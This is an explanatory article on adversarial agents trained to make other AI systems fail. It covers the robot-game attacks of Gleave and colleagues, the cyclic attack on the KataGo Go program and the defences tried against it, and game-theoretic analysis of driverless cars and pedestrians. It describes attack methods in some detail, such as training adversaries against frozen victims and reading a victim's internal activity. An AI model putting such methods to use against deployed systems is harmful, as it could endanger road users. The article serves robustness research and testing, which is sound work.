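# Testing adversarial agents: from board games to driving simulators with pedestrians

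## What is an adversarial agent, and what is the realism gap?

An adversarial agent is an AI agent trained to make another AI system, the victim, fail. The two share an environment, and the adversary can affect the victim only through its own actions there, much as a chess player can affect an opponent only by moving pieces. Researchers have tested adversarial agents mostly in board games, grid worlds and simulated sports, but to explain why the subject matters, they usually give the example of a self-driving car among pedestrians.

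Most other research on attacking AI systems assumes an attacker with more direct access. Changing the pixels of a camera image can make a neural network misread it, often with changes too small for a person to see, and similar attacks work on systems that choose actions. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of these attacks, says they assume the attacker can read the victim's observation channel or infer what passes along it. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) points out that most of them also need real-time access. For a car, that would mean getting into the link between camera and computer while the car is moving.

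A pedestrian can change what a car's camera records only by moving, for example by stepping off the kerb, stopping halfway or turning back, and a real scene could produce any of these changes. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) bases its threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do) on this limit. The paper notes that pedestrians and other drivers cannot "add noise to arbitrary pixels, or make a building disappear". Its attacker therefore controls only one body in a world shared with the victim. The attacker wants the victim to lose and may watch the victim act as often as they like, but cannot look inside the victim's network.

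Driving motivates the paper by Gleave and colleagues, but their experiments used simulated robots playing games. They trained adversaries against these robots in penalty shootouts, sumo bouts and a game in which one robot tries to run past another, and the adversaries beat most of their victims. The victims received the positions of the opponent's joints as a list of numbers instead of camera images.

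### How the attack becomes an ordinary learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and acts, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, to increase the total reward. The policy is now usually a neural network. An adversarial policy is one trained with a reward for making a particular other agent fail.

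In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits the method with producing strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess and poker. The robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had also trained by self-play for at least 680 million timesteps, so they were strong players by the standards of their games.

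The usual model of several agents in one world is the Markov game. For one adversary and one victim it consists of

M = (S, Aₐ, Aᵥ, T, Rₐ, Rᵥ).

S is the set of states. On a street, a state might include the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. Aₐ and Aᵥ are the sets of actions available to the adversary and the victim. T is the transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state and depends only on the present state and both actions. Rₐ and Rᵥ are the two players' rewards. Each player tries to maximize its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Gleave and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 per step, so a win a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The game is zero-sum if the two rewards always add up to zero, and general-sum otherwise. Driving is general-sum because both sides lose in a crash.

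Training both agents at once is hard, since each is part of the other's environment and that environment keeps changing. The attack avoids the difficulty by holding the victim's policy, πᵥ, fixed. The adversary then faces a new transition rule:

Tₐ(s′ | s, a) = Σ πᵥ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, a is the adversary's action, and the sum runs over the victim's possible actions b. The adversary's reward is averaged over the victim's actions in the same way. The victim's behaviour is now part of how the environment responds to the adversary, so the victim is no longer treated as a player.

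In an invented example, a car brakes nine times in ten when a pedestrian steps into the street, and nothing happens. One time in ten it drives on, and half of those cases end in a collision. For the adversary, the car is just part of a street where stepping out leads to a collision with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If stepping out a second later raised that probability to 0.2, training would tend to find the later step by trial and error, without a model of how the car works.

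The remaining problem is a Markov decision process, the single-agent problem that standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to solve. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the general result that if all other agents keep to fixed policies, the remaining agent faces a Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is exactly a best response to theirs. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the reduction to a group of adversaries among many other agents.

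The result no longer holds once the other agents start learning too. This may not matter much for the car. Gleave and colleagues argue that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it, so a deployed vehicle would not adapt to an attack. But human drivers and pedestrians do adapt, and a simulation that keeps their policies fixed leaves this out.

A victim may act on memory as well as its current sensor readings, as a car does when it tracks a pedestrian who has walked behind a van. In Garrido-Merchán's treatment, that memory must count as part of the state, and an adversary that cannot observe it has a harder problem because some of the state is hidden. In the robot games, all but one of the victims had networks with memory, and the attack still worked on several of those.

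Because the ideal adversary is a best response to the victim, training an adversary helps estimate how badly the victim can do. Training may miss the worst opponent, so the failure rate it finds is a lower bound on the victim's worst-case failure rate. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, recommends testing safety-critical policies by attack for this reason. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one adversary, with a certain amount of training, found nothing.

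### Where researchers run the tests

Test environments differ in how closely they resemble a real street. In board games such as Go and chess, players take turns and both see the whole board. In grid worlds, agents move from cell to cell, while in particle worlds they are points or discs that move on a flat surface. Simulated robot sports add jointed bodies and contact forces, as in the experiments of Gleave and colleagues, which used the MuJoCo simulator.

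Flat traffic simulators place vehicles on a road map with no camera view. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) uses SUMO, one such simulator, for a left turn and a motorway merge. The vehicles change lanes by a built-in rule and never exceed 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Peng and colleagues used another, highway-env, which they call "semi-realistic". They chose it partly because it leaves out perception, which let them study an attack's effect on driving decisions alone.

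Three-dimensional driving simulators render the scene, so a victim can work from simulated camera images. CARLA, an open-source program built on the Unreal game engine, is a common choice. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) uses it to simulate a car turning right across the path of a pedestrian who moves at 1 to 4 metres per second.

Manufacturers can test a real vehicle on a track with dummies or staged traffic, or on public roads among ordinary road users. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum approved in June 2026, will require manufacturers to provide evidence from simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

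### The five parts of the realism gap

The realism gap is the set of differences between a test environment and the place of use that could change whether an attack succeeds. Researchers on automated driving use a similar term, "reality gap", for the difference between a simulated thing and its real counterpart. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of that gap and describes two ways it can spoil a test. If a simulator is more benign than reality, failures that would happen on the road never show up, which gives false confidence. A simulator can also produce false alarms, which are failures that nobody can reproduce outside it. An adversarial test can have both problems at once. For example, a grid world may give the adversary powers that no pedestrian has and also leave out the camera that a pedestrian might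 confuse.

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test set-up into six components: the road and weather, the other actors, perception, localization (the vehicle's estimate of its own position), actuation, and the computer with its driving software. That division suits tests of an actual driving system. Results from games need a broader one, because the victim in a game is a different system and the attacker's abilities are also in doubt. The division used here has five parts: the victim, the adversary's powers, the other road users, the physics and sensors, and what counts as failure.

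In a game, the victim is often a single neural network that takes in the state of play and returns a move. A deployed car has a driving stack, which is a chain of sensors, perception, tracking, prediction, planning, control and fixed rules. An error in one network may disappear later in the chain, but the chain may also have weaknesses that no game-playing network has.

The adversary's powers include what it can do, what it knows and how much it can practise. The robot adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps against the same network they would later face. A pedestrian could get that much practice only by running a copy of the car's software, or a good imitation, in a simulator. Pedestrians also have physical limits, since a running person cannot reverse direction in one step as a piece in a grid world can.

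Two-player games have no other road users. The motorway scenario of Peng and colleagues has three victims, three adversaries and two other vehicles, so the road is still nearly empty. Adding agents widens the gap, according to *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024), because their interactions are hard to transfer from simulation to reality. Timing contributes to this difficulty, since simulators tend to make every agent act at the same time step, while real agents do not. *Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real* (2022) lists this difference alongside the agents' limited perception and unreliable communication.

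Sensors determine what information reaches the victim, and physics determines how quickly the vehicle can respond. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) distinguish a perception gap, between simulated and real sensor readings, from an actuation gap, between simulated and real vehicle motion. Both contribute to a third difference, in how the driving system behaves. A board game has neither gap because it has no sensor noise or braking distance.

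Failure is easy to define in a game because the rules determine who loses. Peng and colleagues also report a "winning rate" for their cars, and they reward their adversaries both for damaging the victim and for delaying it, which are very different outcomes on a road. Even a collision can be hard to interpret. If a pedestrian leaps out two metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car covers the distance in about 0.14 seconds, too quickly for any driver to stop. An avoidable collision, one that a competent driver in the same position could have prevented, is more informative. The United Nations rules use a similar standard, requiring automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News.

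### Modelling an attacker and searching for faults

How much these differences matter depends on what the adversary is for. Some researchers train one to represent a real attacker. Peng and colleagues, for example, imagine someone who causes crashes among one brand's cars for commercial advantage. For this use, the adversary must have only powers that a real person could have, and that person needs a reason to take the risk.

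Others use adversaries to search for faults, with no attacker in mind. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the general set-up. An adversary chooses a sequence of disturbances x, for instance the movements of a pedestrian. The simulation, f, turns x into a sequence of states, and a safety property ψ says what must hold throughout, such as that the test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. The simplest task is falsification, which means finding any x for which f(x) violates ψ. A harder one is to find the most likely such x, given a model p(x) of how probable each disturbance is in the real environment. Hardest to supply, and most relevant to certification, is the overall probability of failure:

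P(fail) = the probability, when x is drawn from p(x), that f(x) violates ψ.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) is an example of fault-searching. A language model sets the starting positions and speeds of two adversarial cars in CARLA to cause collisions with a third car, which runs on the simulator's built-in autopilot.

An adversary used to find faults may have powers that no attacker has, since nobody needs to carry out the attack. A child running after a ball might accidentally make the same movement that the adversary learned in training. For this use, realism depends largely on p(x). If a car fails only when a pedestrian zigzags at exact intervals, the fault is real but may never cause a crash. Gleave and colleagues proposed adversarial policies for both purposes. Their robot adversaries, with 20 million steps of practice against one frozen network, are poor models of pedestrians, but they found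 real weaknesses in their victims.

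## What have attacks in games shown?

The main evidence comes from simulated robots and programs that play Go. The robot experiments, by Gleave and colleagues, came first. Their controls matter as much as their win rates, because a win alone does not show whether the adversary confused its victim or simply outplayed it.

### Simulated robots

The experiments used four two-player games. In Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout, the victim kicks and the adversary keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots compete in a round arena, and the last one standing wins. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

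Other researchers had already trained and published the victims, training some of them for up to 1,360 million timesteps. Each adversary's training was less than 3% as long as its victim's and took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so it got no specific reward for standing, running or blocking.

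In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker learned to fall down and never stands up. It lies in a contorted position, and the runner loses its balance without being touched. This blocker wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversarial goalkeeper never stands up either.

To check whether the fallen robot was simply in the way, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, typical starting pose. A runner that could not see the adversary won 99% of games against it. When the runner could not see a normal blocker, the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%. So the adversary wins through what the runner sees, even though the runner needs to see its opponent in ordinary play.

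Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would be enough to beat the victims, using one opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so strangeness alone was not enough there. In Kick and Defend they won as many as 30% to 50%. A motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, so this game is weaker evidence of a targeted attack. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity from normal games. The adversaries produced the least typical activity, slightly less typical than the random opponent did.

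The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The attack did much worse in Sumo Ants, which uses four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because they hypothesised that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. A humanoid's joint positions take up 24 of those numbers, and an ant's take up 15. The result fits the hypothesis, but it compares only two bodies, and it could also be explained by four-legged robots being harder to topple.

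The researchers then tried to repair the runner by training it further against its adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against a normal blocker. Training against a random mix of the two opponents preserved more of this skill, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runners. The retraining had apparently removed the confusion but left a more ordinary physical weakness. The researchers thought that the same defence might work on a larger scale.

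### A superhuman Go program

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the robots performed below human level, so they may have lost because they were not very good. Go offers a way to test this, since the best Go programs are far better than any person.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by completely surrounding them. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure then examines possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined, and more visits per move make the program stronger. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move.

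In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any player. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.

Training differed from ordinary self-play in two ways. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When looking ahead, it also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost nearly every game against a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough.

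The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU days (days of work for one graphics processor), or 0.13% of the number used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

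Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a much more serious one, the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. This adversary took 2,223 GPU days to train, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

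The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. More search helps KataGo, but at ten million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary beats KataGo by relying on a blunder that KataGo makes and people do not. It otherwise plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. Wang and colleagues treat its losses to amateurs as evidence that they had found an exploit, since a better player than KataGo would have beaten amateurs too.

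Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability, which is how much a victim's worst possible opponent gains over what perfect play would allow:

E(πᵥ) = max over πₐ of U(πₐ, πᵥ) − V

Here πᵥ is the victim's policy, πₐ is any policy the opponent might use, U is the opponent's expected result, and V is the opponent's expected result when both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players swap colours between games, V is 0.5. The opponent's win rate of 97.3% therefore puts KataGo's exploitability at at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. In theory, an idealized form of self-play converges to a strategy with zero exploitability, which was one reason to expect a program like KataGo to be hard to exploit.

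### Whether people can use the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the cyclic attack from records of the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on KGS, a public Go server, according to *Human games*, the team's collection of game records. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

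In ordinary play, even a small advantage for the human matters. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone advantage, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Few people in the Go world had expected him to win. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already beaten it.

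Pelrine's version of the attack also worked better against other programs than the adversary's did. The trained adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search predicted KataGo's moves, and these opponents played differently. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

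Finding the cyclic attack took a great deal of computation, but a person could then learn it from a few game records. This weakens one objection to treating adversarial policies as a practical threat, that no human attacker could practise for millions of games. People could learn the attack because it is a general plan that tolerates variation. A trick that depended on exact timing or an exact sequence of moves would be harder for a person to copy.

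### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This seemed to have worked by May 2023, when the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

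Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks that had trained for longer on such positions, and they tested two defences of their own. In the first, they repeated a cycle nine times, training the victim against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved victim. For the second, they trained a Go program built on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might evaluate the safety of a group by a local rule that fails for large rings.

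The table gives the results of new attacks on each defence. The figures come from Tseng and colleagues' paper, except for the 27%, which is from their online summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
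| Same network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same victim | Cyclic, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same victim | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was new. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, apparently playing as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The other attacks were all variants of the ring that differed in size, position and contents in ways a person would find minor. The victims had learned to handle the rings they met in training, but not slightly different ones.

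The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, the victim lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The newly trained adversary won 81% of games when the victim's search budget was 512 visits but almost none at 4,096, and further training did not help it. But the last adversary of the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so even a large search budget did not make the victim safe.

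The transformer result is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that trains only against itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly.

The networks in these studies are now out of date. KataGo switched to transformers in August 2026, and the strongest network in its main training run is now a transformer, according to KataGo's training site. The site's update notes cover speed and playing strength but not the cyclic weakness. The 2026 networks have had far more training than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so they could be more robust, but the change of architecture is no reason to assume they are. The latest network in the two studies, from May 2024, lost more than half its games to a new attack. The robustness of the current networks is unknown until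 someone trains a new adversary against them.

### Making attacks cheaper and more varied

It is hard to say whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage, because the answer depends on which amounts of computation are compared. The adversary that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim, but most of the victim's computation went into learning Go in the first place. Within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that blocking any one known attack takes little computation, and that a defender might succeed by training against a large enough collection of attacks, which would have to be found with a reasonable amount of computation.

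One way to reduce the training an adversary needs is to give it information from inside the victim's network. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, using a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of eleven players. Some adversaries saw only the game, as in the robot experiments. Others also received information from the victim's network at every step, such as its internal activity or the probabilities it assigned to its next actions. The adversaries that could see the internal activity did as well after 5 million timesteps as those that saw only the game did after 50 million.

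Developers always have this kind of access to their own systems and outside attackers usually do not, so a developer can run a stronger test than most attackers could. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a system may miss faults that inside access would reveal. In a separate test on a simulated running robot, training against adversaries with inside access gave no clear improvement over training against ordinary ones, so their experiments do not show that inside access makes faults easier to fix.

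The other problem is that training one adversary tends to produce only one kind of attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) instead searches for starting situations in which TiZero, a strong football-playing agent, performs badly. The method sorts these situations into 160 cells of the pitch by the ball's position, and for each cell it keeps the one in which TiZero falls furthest short of a reference player. The resulting map of weaknesses includes situations that involve the offside rule. This is closer to searching for faults than to modelling an attacker, since no opponent has to bring the situations about.

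### When a game is the place of use

A result from a board game is a toy result only when the game stands in for something else. KataGo's purpose is to play Go, and since 2019 amateurs and professionals have used it as a training partner and to analyse their games. Testing it at Go therefore tests it where people use it, and its serious weakness matters for the deployed program whether or not the finding transfers to other settings. Pelrine's games on KGS were close to a field test, because he played by the normal rules against a bot that his team did not run.

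The early-passing attack in the Go research has little bearing on how people use KataGo, because it worked against the program without search and depended on a scoring system designed for computer Go. The robot games, such as wrestling in MuJoCo, have no practical use themselves, so those results matter only for what they suggest about other systems.

KataGo shows that an AI system can perform extremely well on average and still perform badly in the worst case. But we can't estimate from one example how common such weaknesses are in AI systems, or how easily anyone could find them in a car.

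Tseng and colleagues argue that other systems should be harder to protect than Go programs. The attacker in Go has few options, and the program is far better than any human and trained to resist a hostile opponent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. If self-play causes the weakness, systems that learn in other ways may not share it, although they may have others. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) offers some evidence that the problem extends beyond Go. It reports that self-play agents in simplified poker and several other games are also brittle, but its attacker removes options from the victim, which an opponent in those games cannot do.

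The history of KataGo's defences may be the more useful result for anyone testing a safety-critical system. Several times, a defended program resisted the known attack almost perfectly and then lost to a new one. Likewise, if a car no longer fails against last year's adversarial pedestrian, that shows only that it can resist a known attack. Evidence of robustness would require training a new adversary against the updated car.

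Nearly all of these victims played zero-sum games, in which an adversary can make its victim lose only by winning. This isn't true in general-sum games, such as driving. In a cooperative game, for instance, an adversary can make its partner fail just by sabotaging its own part of the task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tries to solve this problem.

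## Why is driving a different kind of game?

To get from a beaten robot or Go program to a warning about self-driving cars, an argument needs four premises:

1. The car's driving system has the same kind of weakness as the victim in the game.
2. A person on the road can make the moves that exploit it.
3. That person can learn enough about the car to find those moves.
4. The result counts as a failure of the car.

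All four held when researchers attacked KataGo at Go. For a car, any of them could be false.

Driving systems fail in different ways under attack, so a weakness in one is only weak evidence about the next. A weakness in a simulated wrestler is weaker evidence still, although the best argument for a shared weakness is that it has turned up in systems as different as simulated wrestlers and a superhuman Go program. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested two lane-changing programs in the CARLA simulator. One followed hand-written rules about safe gaps, and the other had learned by trial and error when to start the manoeuvre. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time in ordinary traffic. They then trained the three surrounding cars to interfere. The learned program crashed in 90.6% of runs, while the rule-based one avoided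 most crashes but completed only 7.1% of its lane changes because the other cars blocked it. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) reports adversarial tests of three other driving policies. Two each failed 51% of the time but had different kinds of collision, and a third, partly learned policy failed half as often.

It is harder to say whether the blocked car failed, because it rarely hit anything but also got nowhere. On a road, the answer depends on what each side wants and what each can lose.

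### A crossing worked two ways

In an invented example, a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing at the same moment. Each must go or yield without knowing what the other will do. Payoffs are in seconds, with the car's first:

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −5 |
| **Car yields** | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. This game has three. In two of them, one side always goes and the other always yields. In the third, both sides choose at random. If the pedestrian goes with probability q, the car's expected payoff is −100q if it goes and −5 if it yields. These are equal when q = 0.05, and because the game is symmetric, the car also goes 5% of the time. They therefore crash in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of encounters, or one in 400. Each loses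 5 seconds on average.

To make the game zero-sum, replace the pedestrian's payoff with the negative of the car's. The pedestrian now gains 100 from a crash. If the car goes with probability p and the pedestrian always goes, the car expects

−100p − 5(1 − p) = −5 − 95p.

Any p above zero makes this worse, so the best car always yields and loses 5 seconds. A strategy that gives the best guaranteed result against the worst possible opponent is called maximin. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) finds the same contrast in Chicken, where two drivers head for a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. With his payoffs, drivers swerve 90% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, but a maximin driver always swerves.

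The zero-sum version treats being run over as the pedestrian's best result, so it leaves out the pedestrian's interest in staying alive. It also leaves out everyone else who uses the crossing. A car designed for a pedestrian who wants to be hit waits for all of them, although almost none want a crash.

The general-sum version leaves out malice. It also assumes that both sides know the payoffs and that a crash is equally bad for both. Suppose the pedestrian loses 10,000 in a crash rather than 100. In the new mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian still goes 5% of the time, but the car now goes 0.05% of the time. Each side's probabilities only have to make the other side indifferent between its options, so a greater danger to the pedestrian changes only the car's behaviour. Real pedestrians probably don't behave this way, which is a reason not to treat the mixed equilibrium as a forecast.

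### Why an optimal driver can be exploited

Gleave and colleagues restricted their experiments to zero-sum games because "in collaborative games like driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable". In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal policy cannot be exploited, so KataGo's heavy losses prove it was not playing optimally.

The crossing game has no such guarantee. Suppose the car follows its mixed-equilibrium strategy and goes 5% of the time, but the pedestrian now always goes. The car's expected payoff falls from −5 to −9.75, and crashes rise twentyfold, from 0.25% of encounters to 5%. The pedestrian's expected payoff is still −100 × 0.05 = −5, so an adversary can do this harm to a car playing an equilibrium strategy without being worse off on average.

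A car that has adapted perfectly to its surroundings is exploitable too. If 1% of pedestrians step out whatever happens and the rest yield, the car loses 1 second on average by going and 5 by yielding, so the optimal car always goes. An adversary who steps out every time then causes a crash every time. The car should start yielding only when more than 5% of pedestrians behave like this. Ganzfried's "safe equilibrium" similarly assumes that the opponent tries to do harm with some probability and otherwise acts in their own interest. The best policy then depends on how common attackers are, which nobody can learn by examining the car.

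In a single encounter, the car has good reason to yield. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) discusses games that the economist John Harsanyi called "unprofitable", in which maximin play earns each side as much as equilibrium play. In the crossing, the car loses 5 seconds on average whether it plays the mixed equilibrium or always yields, so it gains nothing by accepting the risk of a crash. But pedestrians who know that the car always yields will always go, so they lose nothing while the car loses 5 seconds every time.

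Two sensible road users can also crash with no adversary present. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) explains that equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, meaning that a strategy from one equilibrium works equally well against a strategy from another. Equilibrium strategies at the crossing are not interchangeable. If a driver from a town where pedestrians wait meets a pedestrian from a town where cars wait, both go, because each follows the convention that works at home.

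These problems reappear when researchers choose a reward for an adversarial car. Chen and colleagues found that a purely zero-sum reward could teach the surrounding cars simply to ram the test car. They therefore used

r(adversary) = −r(test car) + β · r(rules),

where r(rules) is −50 when an adversary breaks a traffic law and zero otherwise, and β sets how much that matters. With β at 0.1, the car behind learned to accelerate suddenly into the test car, although it would be to blame for the accident. Crash rates fell as β rose. The 90.6% crash rate comes from β = 1, so it partly reflects a number that the researchers chose.

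Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, identify another problem with zero-sum rewards. A driving program earns reward for speed and comfort as well as safety, so an adversary that minimizes the total may make the ride uncomfortable without causing a collision. They therefore reward their adversary only for collisions. This makes the game general-sum, but the adversary is still unlike a pedestrian because it acts by altering the car's observations and cannot be injured. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) keeps the game zero-sum and instead restrains the adversary by requiring it to stay close to a reference model.

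A crash may also not be the driving software's fault. Adversaries trained to be as hostile as possible often cause collisions that no driving policy could avoid, according to *FREA* (2024). *ScenePilot* (2026) therefore looks for situations that are physically solvable but in which the driving software is likely to fail, and estimates these two conditions separately.

### How people treat a car that yields

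The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball applied the game of Chicken to crosswalks. Pedestrians today usually give way even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. They can cross "with impunity" in front of an autonomous car that has enough room to brake, according to Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. According to UC Santa Cruz's account of his research, this disadvantage could slow the cars in cities and hold back their adoption.

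Some evidence suggests that people do behave differently around these cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of other human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the human drivers, and the difference remained among cars at similar speeds. But these cut-ins don't look much like attacks. Gaps of less than 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were rarer in front of the Waymo cars (9.1% against 14.4%), and the merging cars were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo cars, so the gap was usually growing already. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo cars' caution, or they may have judged correctly that a car that brakes reliably needs less room.

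In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), people played one-off economic games for small sums of money. Participants in the United States cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human one, and they felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. Participants in Japan treated both alike. In a similar experiment, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperated less with AI agents that always cooperated than with other people, but they cooperated with fair agents as much as with people. Nobody risked injury in these games, so the results are better evidence about attitudes than about crossing roads. Still, they suggest that people may treat a car that sometimes takes its turn better than one that always gives way.

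Waymo seems to have reached a similar view. One of its directors told the Wall Street Journal that the company has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars become disruptive (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). In the crossing game, this means yielding less often, which gives up some protection against a hostile pedestrian but lets the car make better progress among ordinary ones.

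Being stopped can also endanger a car's passenger, not just delay them, even if the car never hits anyone. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that vandalism against a Waymo car left its passenger helpless and in grave danger.

### Information, timing and numbers

At a crossing, the car cannot observe the pedestrian's intentions, and the pedestrian may not know whether they have been seen or whether a person is driving. Suppose that in the crossing example autonomous cars always yield and human drivers go half the time. If a share p of cars is autonomous and the pedestrian cannot tell which, the pedestrian's average loss from going is 100 × 0.5 × (1 − p). This is less than the 5 seconds lost by yielding only if p is above 90%. A pedestrian who can recognize an autonomous car can go in front of it even when p is lower.

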